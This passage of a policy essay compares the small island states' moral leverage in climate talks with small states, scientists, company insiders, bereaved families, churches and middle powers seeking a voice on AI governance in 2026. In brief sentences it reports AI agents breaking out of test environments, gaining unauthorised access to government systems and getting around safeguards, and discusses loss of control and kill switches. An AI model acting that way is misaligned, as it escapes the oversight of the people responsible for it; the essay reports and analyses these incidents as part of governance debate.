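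Comparing Paris with Copenhagen points the other way. Mentioning 1.5 °C as a goal would have bound large states no more in 2009 than in 2015, since the Copenhagen accord had no legal force, yet China reportedly insisted on removing it. If large states always conceded harmless wording, the islands should have won the mention in 2009. Between the two conferences, the scientific review took place, a much larger coalition formed, and several rich countries changed governments. Those changes fit the first two explanations, but they came so close together that it is hard to say which mattered more.

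Antalya is hard for the sceptics to explain too. Governments had already agreed in 2023 to transition away from fossil fuels, and repeating the phrase would not have forced anyone to close a well. Some producers still preferred no pact at all. Perhaps a government always sees a risk in words that name its country's main export. The International Court of Justice may also have made governments warier when it used earlier COP decisions to interpret what states owe, since a government that signs a vague sentence today cannot be sure how a judge will read it.

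British policy in 2026 shows why it helps to judge wording and money separately. Britain joined the refusal in Antalya to accept a text that did not mention fossil fuels, and in the same year it halved its pledge to the Green Climate Fund. Voters' concern for vulnerable countries may be strong enough to make a government defend wording on fossil fuels but too weak to protect climate funding. A producer such as Saudi Arabia has more to lose from the wording than from the funding.

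On the evidence so far, the sceptics best explain how much large states were willing to concede. They are much less convincing on why the concession took the form of 1.5 °C, and why it came in 2015. Internal papers from the Paris delegations could settle more of these questions than another study of speeches. If American or Indian lawyers advised that the wording would change nothing, and ministers agreed to it for that reason, the sceptics are largely right. Notes about voters and campaigners at home would support the theory that strong states grant the islands their authority. If ministers had meant to refuse but changed their minds after hearing the science, or after deBrum offered them allies on the five-year reviews, the islands' own leadership would look more important.

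## Whether small states could speak for those at risk from AI

The islands' record in the climate talks suggests six conditions that help weak countries become a moral voice. The harm is visible and reaches them early. They did little to cause it. They have a seat where governments make the decisions. Scientists broadly accept that the danger is real. Their demand is short and measurable. Powerful allies take up that demand. These conditions are inferred from one case and haven't been tested. Meeting them doesn't guarantee success, since the islands met nearly all of them in Antalya and still left without a pact. But they can be used to compare AOSIS in 2015, when it won its treaty limit, with the small states that now want to shape the rules for AI.

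### How AOSIS met the conditions in 2015

By the Paris conference, island leaders could point to floods that had already happened and to their tiny share of emissions. They also had seats in talks that required consensus, so the French presidency could not simply ignore them.

The evidence on 1.5 °C of warming was still thin. But the IPCC had been assessing climate research for 25 years, and most governments argued about how large the danger was rather than whether it existed. The island states' demand for a 1.5 °C limit was short enough to fit on a badge, and powerful countries in the High Ambition Coalition had backed it.

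Small island states got very little at the Copenhagen climate talks in 2009, even though they were among the first harmed by climate change, had done little to cause it, had seats in the negotiations and were asking for a specific limit on warming. By the Paris talks in 2015, they had gained mainly a scientific review and a coalition of allies. A small state hoping for a similar result on AI should therefore probably worry most about science and allies.

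### What small and developing states asked for in September 2026

AI has quickly become a routine subject at the UN. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technology, counted 135 leaders who raised concerns about AI during the General Assembly's high-level week in September, compared with three in 2017 (Global Issues, *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond*, 2026). *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects statements from eleven governments outside the Western AI powers and China. Most wanted a say in the rules or a share of the technology, and hardly any wanted development to slow down.

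Mottley told the assembly that AI would affect every state and therefore needed "rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape". The Bahamas focused more on practical help. The Tribune's *Bastian* (2026) reports that the country's innovation minister, Sebastian Bastian, spoke at two events in New York that week, including a disaster panel where he was the only government representative. He asked for better access to forecasting, satellite imagery and early-warning systems, and for money to train Bahamians to adapt and build such tools. He also wanted Caribbean countries to pool their experts while each kept control of its own critical decisions. A company could meet all these requests without changing how it develops its most capable models.

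Bangladesh and the Democratic Republic of Congo warned that the digital divide could become an AI divide. Congo and South Africa also tied their claims to their minerals, including Congo's cobalt. These minerals give them a kind of structural power that Barbados lacks.

Other governments were wary of limits. Pakistan's foreign minister, Mohammad Ishaq Dar, said he took calls to slow frontier AI seriously, but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping", in which a few countries or companies control access. Nigeria's vice-president, Kashim Shettima, rejected an approach that starts from risk: "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." India defended each nation's right to develop its own models, and Argentina promised not to regulate in advance. Türkiye went furthest in support of limits and called for a UN convention on AI.

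A small state that campaigned for strict limits on AI would therefore face opposition from other developing countries, as Tuvalu did in Copenhagen when China and India opposed the 1.5 °C target.

### The Bridgetown summit

On 22 November 2026, the day the Antalya talks collapsed, António Guterres was in Bridgetown with Mottley. According to allAfrica, he told journalists there that governments had "failed to rise to the level of ambition this crisis demands". The next day the UN and Barbados hosted the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety.

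Barbados was a natural choice because Mottley had been one of the best-known speakers for countries exposed to climate change since her COP26 speech, and her government chaired the Climate Vulnerable Forum. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a UN-backed expert body, was also due to meet there that month. Guterres wanted countries exposed to AI to have a voice in decisions about it, according to EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026). Grenada Chronicle's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026) notes that he has spoken about AI more and more as his term nears its end in December.

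Mottley's reputation still rests mainly on climate. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, had told the UN in September that he would make AI central to Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. He met Mottley three weeks before her summit, and the Prime Minister's Office's *PM meeting with Prime Minister Mottley of Barbados* (2026) praises her leadership on climate but does not mention AI. The summary is short and may leave things out, but it suggests that Britain did not yet see her as a leading voice on AI.

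The UN had expected about 150 participants, in person and online. More than 250 took part from governments, technology companies, AI safety institutes, universities and civil society, according to Xinhua's *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架* (2026). The UN's advance list included ministers from Norway and Finland, a senior American diplomat and Chinese experts. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, sent video messages. So although a small state chaired the meeting, it was not a meeting of a small-state bloc like the one in Malé in 1989.

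#### Mottley's two demands

At the summit, Mottley was asked whether a company that makes frontier models should have to pay if one of its AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) hacked a bank in Barbados. She was also asked whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to that company's models in an emergency. She answered yes to both, allAfrica reports, and said of the kill switch that "it has to be a condition of the sale" that the buyer can end the service.

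In Paris, rich countries refused to accept liability to the islands, but a claim over AI may be easier to prove in one respect. An island that sues over flooding has to trace the water to a particular state's unlawful emissions, whereas a bank might trace an attack to one company's model. The bank would still need records that the company holds, and a court whose rulings the company would obey. A company could also look for a country with more lenient liability rules. In September, Argentina's president, Javier Milei, promised "limited liability for companies operating with AI agents".

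A more basic weakness of the kill switch is that it works only inside the country that uses it. Britain rejected a national kill switch in September. Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026) summarises the government's reasoning that blocking a dangerous model inside Britain would do little if people could still use it, or develop others like it, elsewhere. Hale's *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (2026) reports the same decision. The objection applies even more strongly to Barbados. If someone abroad uses a model to attack a Barbadian bank, cutting off users in Barbados does not stop the attack. The switch would help in a narrower case, where a model that the government has bought starts to malfunction in a hospital or tax office. Even then, officials would hesitate to use it unless they had another way to run the service.

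But larger countries are discussing the same powers. Nation News' *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026) reports that American lawmakers want their government to be able to order dangerous AI tools shut off quickly. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published five days before the summit by the British Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in the country's protection against AI risks, including a power to stop and liability. If Washington gets a kill switch, it might be able to turn off services that Barbados depends on, so Barbados has good reason to want a say in how any such switch works.

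Making the switch a condition of sale also works only if the seller needs the sale. Macron similarly proposed that companies should accept certain safety principles before they can sell in a market, and he could hope to have the European market behind him. But a company could decline to serve Barbados. Caribbean governments would have a better chance if they bought together.

#### The Call to Action and the framework

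The summit issued the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), it urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants also proposed regional pools of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run AI models, to give every country a basic level of computing power. Mottley said they had urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. According to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*, Finland's minister Lulu Ranne took this kind of support as a sign that the summit had heeded Finland's joint appeal with Norway.

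The UN had said beforehand that it expected pledges, but Xinhua's accounts of the summit give no amounts, deadlines or donors. The largest figure came from Guterres, who wants $3 billion for a Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building. He told reporters that the General Assembly had proposed the fund, but Verum Signal's fact-check, *UN Secretary-General Guterres Press Conference* (2026), found that he had proposed it to the assembly himself. Governments have pledged little to the loss and damage fund, which is a reason to doubt that they will provide this money.

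Guterres also asked governments to start discussing a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework and to finish it within a year. It would contain shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, standards, basic transparency requirements, independent oversight of advanced models, and help for countries that cannot do all this alone. Countries could still take different approaches, but they would use comparable tests and the same terms, and learn from one another's serious incidents.

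"It's not a treaty, it's not regulation," Gill said of the framework. He described it as something countries could use to build up their own safety systems. This makes it easier to agree on, but without a treaty or national laws behind them, the independent overseers could examine only what the companies chose to show them. The 1992 climate Convention was also a framework, but it was a binding treaty, so AOSIS had a legal text to build on.

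The organisers never planned a negotiated outcome, so Mottley did not have to bargain over a text that a large state could have weakened. Critics and companies could also attend without committing themselves. But no government had to reveal what it would refuse. The 1989 conference in Malé did not bind anyone either, yet the countries that met there formed AOSIS within about a year. The Bridgetown meeting will look more important if something similar follows.

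At the closing press conference, a reporter asked both hosts whether small states also needed enforceable rules and whether Barbados would lead the effort to get them. In the exchange that followed, Mottley said, among other things, that the Climate Vulnerable Forum has 77 member countries and that uncontrolled AI threatens national security. Her mention of the forum suggests where she might look for a coalition, and the security argument could appeal to large states out of self-interest.

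### A danger that singles out no country

Mottley's claim that AI will affect every state is as good an argument for consulting Belgium as for consulting Barbados. The islands got a hearing in the climate talks by saying that the harm would reach them first and might destroy their countries entirely. In Bridgetown, Guterres referred to AI developers who have warned of a threat to humanity's existence. If they are right, people in Washington and Beijing are in as much danger as people in Bridgetown. An American president who believes the warning already has every reason to act, and a country with no frontier developers is unlikely to persuade one who doesn't.

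On this view, the islands' remaining complaint is that nobody asked them. Barbadians did not choose the risk or build the systems that create it, and most of the profit goes elsewhere. Gayoom's "We did not contribute" would fit this complaint well. But most of humanity could make the same complaint, including 200 million Nigerians, whose government wants less talk of risk. Small states could speak for that majority only if it wanted them to.

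The argument for a special claim starts with smaller disasters. Gill said models may come from "a couple of geographies", but the risks can travel anywhere and many countries have no capacity to deal with them. Citing World Bank figures, he said high-income countries have 500 teams for responding to incidents such as cyberattacks, while low-income countries have six. The comparison is of limited use to the governments making the case, because the World Bank classes Barbados and the Bahamas as high-income. It fits Guinea-Bissau, another AOSIS member, much better.

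A country's size may affect its exposure to AI risks more than its income does. Where there are only a few banks and one electricity company, a single successful attack could affect nearly everyone, much as a flood on an atoll leaves residents with no inland town to move to. A small state is also likely to run its services on foreign models that it did not test and cannot repair. The scientific panel's brief on capacity, published the day before the summit, found that AI models perform far worse and can be less safe in many languages, including Caribbean creoles. If a government relies on AI for hurricane warnings, a failure as a storm approaches could kill people. Bastian worried about whether small states could rely on the technology "when our people need it most".

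So far, though, these are mostly forecasts. The British committee reports that AI agents have broken out of test environments, accessed government systems and bypassed safeguards, but its summary links none of these incidents to small states. Gayoom could describe a real flood, but Mottley's hacked bank was hypothetical. Small states could improve their case by recording and publishing every serious AI failure they suffer, which Guterres has already asked all countries to do.

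They would also be closer to what worries people at home. The day after the summit, the columnist Robert Chase asked whether Barbadians should fear a future like the *Terminator* films, in *Do they really think Skynet is coming?* (Barbados Today, 2026). He answered "Maybe," and said he pays attention when developers say their own systems need safeguards. He then wrote, "My thoughts are closer to home."

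The argument from exposure is the better basis for a campaign, but it supports a narrower claim. Small states can credibly speak for places that will depend on AI without being able to test it, switch it off or recover quickly when it fails. They have no better standing than anyone else to speak about human extinction. A rich country could also cheaply answer the complaint that Barbados is unprepared, by paying for a response team and some GPUs while letting its companies carry on as before. AOSIS would recognise this as the equivalent of offering adaptation money instead of emission cuts.

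### Asking for limits and for access

Small states are asking the same few companies and governments both to restrain AI and to share more of it. Pakistan's warning shows how restraining AI can make it harder to share. The leading companies can most easily afford expensive safety tests, and a freeze on new models would preserve their lead. But faster access increases the damage when a model fails, because more hospitals and banks will be using it. Smith of Microsoft, which sells AI services and would gain from their spread, told the summit that AI was in some ways "moving faster than the speed of safety", but also that it needed to spread faster in the Global South.

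AOSIS seldom had this problem in climate negotiations. It wanted other countries to burn less coal, and few of its members wanted to burn much more themselves. The bloc fell silent on issues where members had something to gain, such as forest credits, and nearly every member has something to gain from AI.

Mottley answers that safety and inclusion cannot be separated, because a country that cannot understand or regulate AI systems cannot protect its people. She is right about testing, since a team that checks how a model behaves in Barbadian dialect needs computers and trained staff that could also build local services. Her answer does not work for the development of frontier models, because more GPUs in Bridgetown will not slow down a laboratory in California or make its next model safer.

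A small-state bloc could try to separate the two by asking for limits only on the few developers at the frontier, and for cheaper access to models that have already passed independent tests. The Kyoto Protocol made a similar distinction between industrialised countries and the rest. India might still object, since a country that hopes to reach the frontier later would face the limits once it got there. But Pakistan and Bangladesh would have less to fear from these limits than from a general slowdown.

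### The other conditions in 2026

| Condition | AOSIS in 2015 | Small states on AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Visible, early harm | Floods and salty groundwater at home | Incidents elsewhere, and forecasts for small states |
| Little responsibility | Less than 1% of emissions | Frontier models come from a few companies in other countries |
| A seat where decisions are made | Parties to a treaty, with decisions by consensus | A voice in UN discussions, but no treaty talks |
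| Accepted science | 25 years of IPCC assessments, with thin evidence on 1.5 °C | A new UN panel that finds safeguards lagging |
| A short, measurable demand | 1.5 °C | A power to cut off a model, voiced by one leader |
| Powerful allies | The EU, the United States and Brazil | The UN secretary-general and some European governments |

Small states meet the second condition most easily, because countries like Barbados did not start the AI race. They are still customers of the AI companies, and a government that puts an untested model in charge of its tax records will share the blame when the model fails.

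The missing seat is a much bigger problem. Guterres said in Bridgetown that 111 of the countries at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July, had never taken part in any discussion on AI. The second Dialogue is due in New York in May 2027. Taking part is progress, but AOSIS had influence because governments needed its agreement to a text, and there is no such text on AI. Companies also make many of the important decisions. Guterres spoke of "the biggest transfer of power in the history of humankind", from states to a small number of companies and people. If he is right, even a consensus of all governments would carry less weight than it does on climate.

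AOSIS members could use their votes in the General Assembly to help pass a resolution on the framework, or to help ask the International Court of Justice what states owe one another when companies they host cause harm abroad. Asking the court now would be risky, as it would have been for climate change in 1991, because the judges would have almost no AI treaties to interpret.

The science is further along than the politics. The UN panel presented its first report in July and warned that safeguards were not keeping pace with what AI can do, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026). Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that Guterres told the Security Council the day after the Bridgetown summit that the panel gives all countries "the same evidence to work from". Campaigners cannot yet turn the worrying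 trend the panel has found into a threshold like 1.5 °C. Public sessions in which governments question the panel's members, modelled on the climate talks' expert dialogue, might help to find one and would suit small delegations.

Guterres's framework has six parts and no number, so it is too long for a slogan. Mottley's switch is simple enough for one, and anyone could check whether a government has a switch. But it would mainly protect the countries that held it, whereas the 1.5 °C limit covered everyone, which is partly why so many countries could support it.

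The contrast with Paris is sharpest in allies. In 2015 the United States joined the islands' coalition in the last week of the talks. In September 2026 Guterres urged competitors in AI to cooperate and warned against "a race to the bottom on AI safety", according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *UN chief urges global AI cooperation* (2026), but he leaves office within weeks of the summit. Norway, Finland and France have launched their own appeals. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) recommends that Britain use its G20 presidency to lead on global guardrails, but adds that this needs the support of the United States and China.

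In Paris, the Marshall Islands could offer the Americans the support of dozens of developing countries against China and India on other parts of the text. Mottley could make a similar offer only if the Climate Vulnerable Forum's 77 members agreed on what they wanted from AI. In September, one member, Bangladesh, was asking for cheaper access to AI.

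## Other candidates: scientists, company insiders, bereaved families, churches and middle-sized states

Mottley has a reputation, a platform and a vote at the UN, but no seat in any binding negotiation over AI and no ally among the countries that build the most capable models. Other groups are also trying to speak for those at risk, and some have what she lacks. The table gives a rough assessment of five of them against the six conditions from AOSIS's record. A group can be strong on one condition for the same reason it is weak on another.

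| | Early harm | Innocence | A seat | Accepted science | Clear demand | Allies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists | None of their own | Weak, since some invented the methods | As advisers | Good on present failures, divided on extinction | A deadline, but no threshold | Nobel laureates and some governments |
| Company insiders | See failures first | Weak, since they build the models | None | Evidence that outsiders can seldom check | Freedom to warn | Scientists and some legislators |
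| Bereaved families | The strongest claim | Strong | In court | Each case needs its own proof | Safer chatbots for children | Parents' groups and legislators |
| Churches | None of their own | Strong | The Vatican can sign treaties | Rely on others | Broad principles | Believers in every country |
| Middle-sized states | Little so far | Mixed, since some invest in AI | Votes at the UN, and markets | Rely on the UN panel and their own institutes | Testing before release | One another, and some companies |

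### Scientists

Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computing, for research on neural networks, the technique behind today's AI models. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers, and he won a Nobel Prize the following year. Both signed a one-sentence statement in May 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

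AI scientists who warn about the technology are persuasive because they are criticising their own work. Hinton told the *New York Times* that part of him regretted his, and a minister can't easily dismiss him as ignorant of the subject or hostile to technology. But he can't say, as Gayoom did, "We did not contribute." Scientists like him have the authority of experts who helped create the danger, which is different from the authority of its victims.

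Their main concrete result is the *International AI Safety Report*. Governments that met at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023 commissioned it, and Bengio led the roughly one hundred experts who published the first full edition in January 2025. It gives ministers a common account of the evidence, much as the IPCC does on climate. The IPCC, however, has governments approve its summaries line by line, which is slow but makes it awkward for them to reject the findings later.

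Scientists have had less success in turning evidence into a demand. Semafor's *World leaders demand consensus on AI safety in open letter* (2025) reports that more than 200 political leaders, Nobel laureates and experts, including Bengio and Hinton, called for an international agreement on "clear and verifiable red lines" by the end of 2026. In late November 2026 Guterres was still asking governments to begin work on a much looser framework, so the deadline will almost certainly pass without an agreement. AOSIS chose a number in 2008 and spent seven years pressing governments to accept it. The red-lines letter set a date but left governments to choose the lines, so no government had to accept or reject a particular one.

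Opponents can also quote Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton and has long dismissed the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence. The three disagree about whether the worst danger is real, which was seldom the dispute at the climate talks. They have less room to disagree about failures that have already happened, so scientists would probably do better to start with those.

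### Company insiders

Employees of AI companies see dangerous behaviour before anyone else, and they may be the only people who can say that a company's public account of a model is wrong. They also have a lot to lose. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the requirement after journalists reported it. That June, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking companies to let staff raise concerns openly.

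California turned part of this demand into law in September 2025. Its frontier AI law forbids large developers from punishing employees for reporting catastrophic dangers, but it covers only those whose job is to assess or manage such risks. An engineer on another team who finds a problem may have less protection.

The insiders' clearest influence on diplomacy came a year later. In the second week of September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads a research team at Anthropic, warned publicly about the speed of AI development. Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026) reports that warnings about AI had prompted Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, to contact leaders abroad. Støre said governments would have stepped in if three heads of arms companies had announced they were losing control of their products. Five days after that report, he and Finland's president launched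 their call for control of frontier models.

Støre made his comparison with company heads, and it is hard to tell how much a researcher's warning added to theirs. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed that leading companies and governments coordinate a slowdown. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk also said that development needed to slow, according to the Jamaica Gleaner, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta distanced himself from the idea. Donald Trump dismissed the claim that AI might destroy humanity as "a HOAX", the word he uses for climate change.

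All these people are still building the thing they warn about, so a listener may reasonably ask why they don't stop. The listener may also suspect that a frightening warning doubles as an advertisement for a powerful product, or that established companies want rules their smaller rivals can't afford. Former employees can answer these doubts better than chief executives, but they lose access to new evidence when they leave, and their knowledge is out of date within a year or so.

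### Families suing over chatbots

Megan Garcia's son Sewell Setzer was 14 when he died by suicide in Florida in February 2024, after months of conversations with a chatbot made by Character.AI. That October she sued the company, its founders and Google. In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, who had confided in ChatGPT. OpenAI denied that it had caused his death. Both families testified to a US Senate subcommittee in September 2025.

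Bereaved families come closest of the five groups to the islanders' position. They were harmed early, they did nothing to create the technology, and their loss has already happened. They may also have better evidence than an island suing over a flood, because an AI company keeps a written record of each user's conversations with its model. A court still has to decide whether those conversations caused a death, which is difficult when a young person was already in distress.

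Bereaved families have also won the most concrete changes. OpenAI introduced parental controls within weeks of the Senate hearing. Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended conversations with its chatbots, and California passed a law requiring companion chatbot companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of Garcia's case to proceed and treated the app as a product for her claims about its design. If higher courts agree, companies will find it harder to argue that a chatbot's output is just speech, which might one day help Mottley's hypothetical bank. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no jury decided what had caused her son's death.

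The UN has taken up the subject too. In July 2026 its scientific panel listed harm to users' mental health among its concerns. That month Guterres also proposed an AI Child Safety Pledge at the UN's first AI dialogue in Geneva, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

The families' losses are not evidence that AI could escape human control or help someone build a biological weapon. A company could make its chatbot very careful with teenagers and still release a model that can hack into banks. The remedies also differ, since age checks and crisis procedures do little about the most dangerous capabilities, and a limit on the next frontier model would not protect a child who is using last year's. Campaigners who present these deaths as an early stage of human extinction go beyond the evidence and risk using a family's grief for a cause the family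 did not choose.

### Pope Leo XIV and other religious leaders

Two days after his election in May 2025, Pope Leo XIV told the cardinals that he had chosen his name because of Leo XIII, who responded to the industrial revolution with a famous letter on workers' rights in 1891. The new pope said that AI posed new challenges to human dignity, justice and labour. In January 2026, he warned about chatbots that imitate affection and influence people's emotions.

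A pope can reach voters whom no island leader can. Roughly a fifth of American adults are Catholic, and Leo is the first pope from the United States. That audience matters a lot if moral authority depends on public feeling inside powerful countries. The Vatican sells no AI models, so critics can't easily accuse Leo of wanting to hold back a competitor. The Vatican also has diplomats, observer status at the UN and the right to join treaties, which the scientists and the families lack.

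The Vatican's best-known result, the Rome Call for AI Ethics, is older than his papacy. The Vatican's Pontifical Academy for Life launched this set of principles, which includes transparency, inclusion and reliability, in February 2020, and Microsoft and IBM signed it at once. In July 2024 leaders from other world religions signed it in Hiroshima. The companies could sign because principles this general did not require them to cancel or delay anything. A demand for "dignity" is also too general, because both sides of almost any argument about AI can claim to defend it.

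Religious leaders also depend on others for the facts. Pope Francis published his letter on the environment six months before the Paris conference and could draw on the IPCC's reports. Pope Leo has to choose between experts who disagree about catastrophic risk from AI. The Catholic Church's record on child abuse also weakens its standing with many people on protecting the young, the subject on which religious leaders might otherwise be most persuasive.

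### The Finnish-Norwegian call

Governments without leading AI companies can do something the other four groups can't, which is pass laws and vote at the UN. On 21 September 2026 Støre and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, published a joint appeal, which the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives in full. They wrote that capable AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. They made three demands:

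1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that every region has scientific capacity and evaluations it can trust.
3. UN members should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring governments together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

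These demands are more specific than the red-lines letter, and the second addresses some of the complaints that developing countries made at the General Assembly. But the leaders directed their demand for mandatory testing at companies. Testing is mandatory only if someone can punish a company for skipping it, and the leaders did not commit their own parliaments to doing so. They also left the thresholds undefined. Someone would have to specify which capability is equivalent to 1.5 °C, and how to measure it, before a new institution could know when to call a meeting.

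At launch, 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission had signed. Besides Norway and Finland, the countries were Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The list remains open and may have grown. Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 countries a day later in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, and noted that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed.

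Singapore was the only member of AOSIS on the original list, and it is hardly typical of the group. Bahrain is also a small island country, but it does not belong to AOSIS. The list included nobody from the Caribbean, Latin America or the Pacific islands, although Barbados was to host the UN's summit on the same subject two months later. Adding Barbados or Tuvalu would not have given the leaders much more market power, but it would have made it harder for critics to describe the call as a project of rich countries and their friends. Countries like these could have supported the demand as the leaders had written it.

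The signatories have their own interests in AI. Norway's sovereign wealth fund is a large shareholder in American technology companies, including Microsoft and Nvidia, and an Emirati state-backed fund has invested in OpenAI. In November Norway also agreed with Britain to cooperate on AI. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers computing power and defence as well as security and international governance. These governments stand to gain from the companies they want to restrain, which was never true of Tuvalu and coal. That need not make them insincere. Støre argued that AI could strengthen the economy and public services, and that only the most advanced models had to develop at a pace people could control, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026).

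The European Commission's signature may prove the most useful, because the EU has a large enough market that it can make outside testing a condition of sale.

### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, Emmanuel Macron, who had not signed the September appeal, gathered about 50 political leaders, company heads and researchers, many of them by video. They produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries, ten companies and four civil society groups as the first signatories, including Bengio's research organisation, LawZero.

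Five of the six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway) had already signed in September, so France was the only new government. Companies also signed this time, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and France's Mistral. The signatories promised to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models, to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format, and to follow safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. They also accepted the principle of independent outside evaluation. They named the Finnish-Norwegian call as part of the groundwork, so it can be credited with one concrete result, which is that two of the leading AI companies endorsed some of the same ideas within seven weeks.

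CeSIA, a French AI safety group that had helped organise the red-lines letter, complained that the Paris Call was too weak. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reports that companies promised shutdown mechanisms and outside testing but did not agree on shared limits to risk. A company can therefore have a model tested, publish the results and release the model whatever they show. The promise to follow national safety standards also has little effect in a country that has set none.

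The official versions of the text differ on an important word. Canada's refers to urgent results in "transparency, incident reporting and risk management", while the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) adds "verification". The difference may just be a late edit, but verification would let outsiders check whether a company had kept its word.

Google, Meta, China and the United States did not sign, although the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussion. The companies that signed can therefore use a rival's lack of promises as an excuse to move more slowly on their own. A voluntary declaration is still useful if journalists and employees use it to catch a company breaking its word. AOSIS made much use of wording that seemed harmless when governments agreed to it, but it had 39 governments and a yearly conference where they could cite it.

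### The atomic bomb survivors and the 2017 treaty

The survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, or *hibakusha*, had a stronger claim to be heard than any of these candidates. The two bombs killed between 110,000 and 210,000 people by the end of 1945. Survivors formed a national organisation in 1956 and spent decades telling people about their burns, their radiation sickness and the deaths of their families.

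For most of that time, governments discussed nuclear weapons mainly in terms of deterrence and the balance between the superpowers. That began to change in 2013 and 2014, when governments met at three conferences in Norway, Mexico and Austria to examine what a nuclear explosion does to people. Survivors testified, and relief organisations explained that they could not cope with the casualties from even one bomb. The nuclear powers were experts in strategy, but the discussion was now about suffering, which the survivors knew best. Austria then invited governments to pledge to work for a legal ban, and well over a hundred did.

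In December 2016 the UN General Assembly voted by 113 to 35 to begin negotiations on a ban on nuclear weapons, under rules that let a majority adopt the result. Setsuko Thurlow, who was 13 when the atomic bomb hit Hiroshima, spoke to the delegates. On 7 July 2017 they adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons by 122 votes to one, and in its preamble they acknowledged the suffering of the *hibakusha*, the survivors of the atomic bombings. The treaty came into force in January 2021, and more than 70 countries have joined.

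None of the nine nuclear-armed states took part in the talks or joined the treaty. The United States, Britain and France said on the day it was adopted that they did not intend ever to join. Japan has also stayed out, because it relies on American nuclear weapons for its defence. Supporters argue that the treaty makes the weapons less respectable and gives banks and pension funds a reason not to invest in their makers. That is plausible, but no nuclear-armed state has given up a warhead because of the treaty.

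Tony deBrum spoke for the Marshall Islands on both nuclear disarmament and climate change. In 1954, when he was nine, he saw an American hydrogen bomb test from a fishing boat. In 2014, as foreign minister, he took all nine nuclear-armed states to the International Court of Justice for failing to negotiate disarmament. Only three of the cases went forward, and the court dismissed them in 2016 without ruling on the main question. At the Paris climate talks in 2015, he brought the High Ambition Coalition together. His moral claim was at least as strong on nuclear weapons as on climate, but large states had less to fear from a pledge to pursue efforts to limit warming to 1.5°C than from a duty to disarm. In Paris he also had allies whose support they needed.

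Weak states can pursue a treaty by consensus or by majority vote. The Paris Agreement needed consensus, so it included the large emitters but required little of them. The nuclear ban needed only a majority, so its supporters could write strict rules, but those rules do not bind anyone who has the weapons. A General Assembly majority could probably write a strict AI treaty too, but the United States and China could ignore it.

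Middle-sized states may also hesitate when a powerful ally objects. Norway hosted the first of the three nuclear conferences but stayed away from the treaty negotiations, as did Finland. The Netherlands cast the only vote against the treaty, and Singapore abstained. All four signed the call on AI in September 2026, but signing did not then require them to defy the United States on any specific issue.

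AI has no equivalent of the *hibakusha*, the survivors of the atomic bombings, because no one has yet lost control of an advanced AI system. The bereaved families can describe a real harm, but it is a different one. Opponents can therefore always call the danger speculative. If the worst predictions are right, a loss of control might leave no survivors to testify, and waiting for one to happen would in any case defeat the campaign's purpose of preventing it.

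Near misses are the closest substitute. If an AI system breaks out of a test environment, investigators can publish what it did and how people stopped it, as they do when two aircraft nearly collide. Such reports can't move an audience as Thurlow could, but they show that a type of failure is possible. Shared reporting of serious incidents is already one of the September demands.

### Could several actors share the part?

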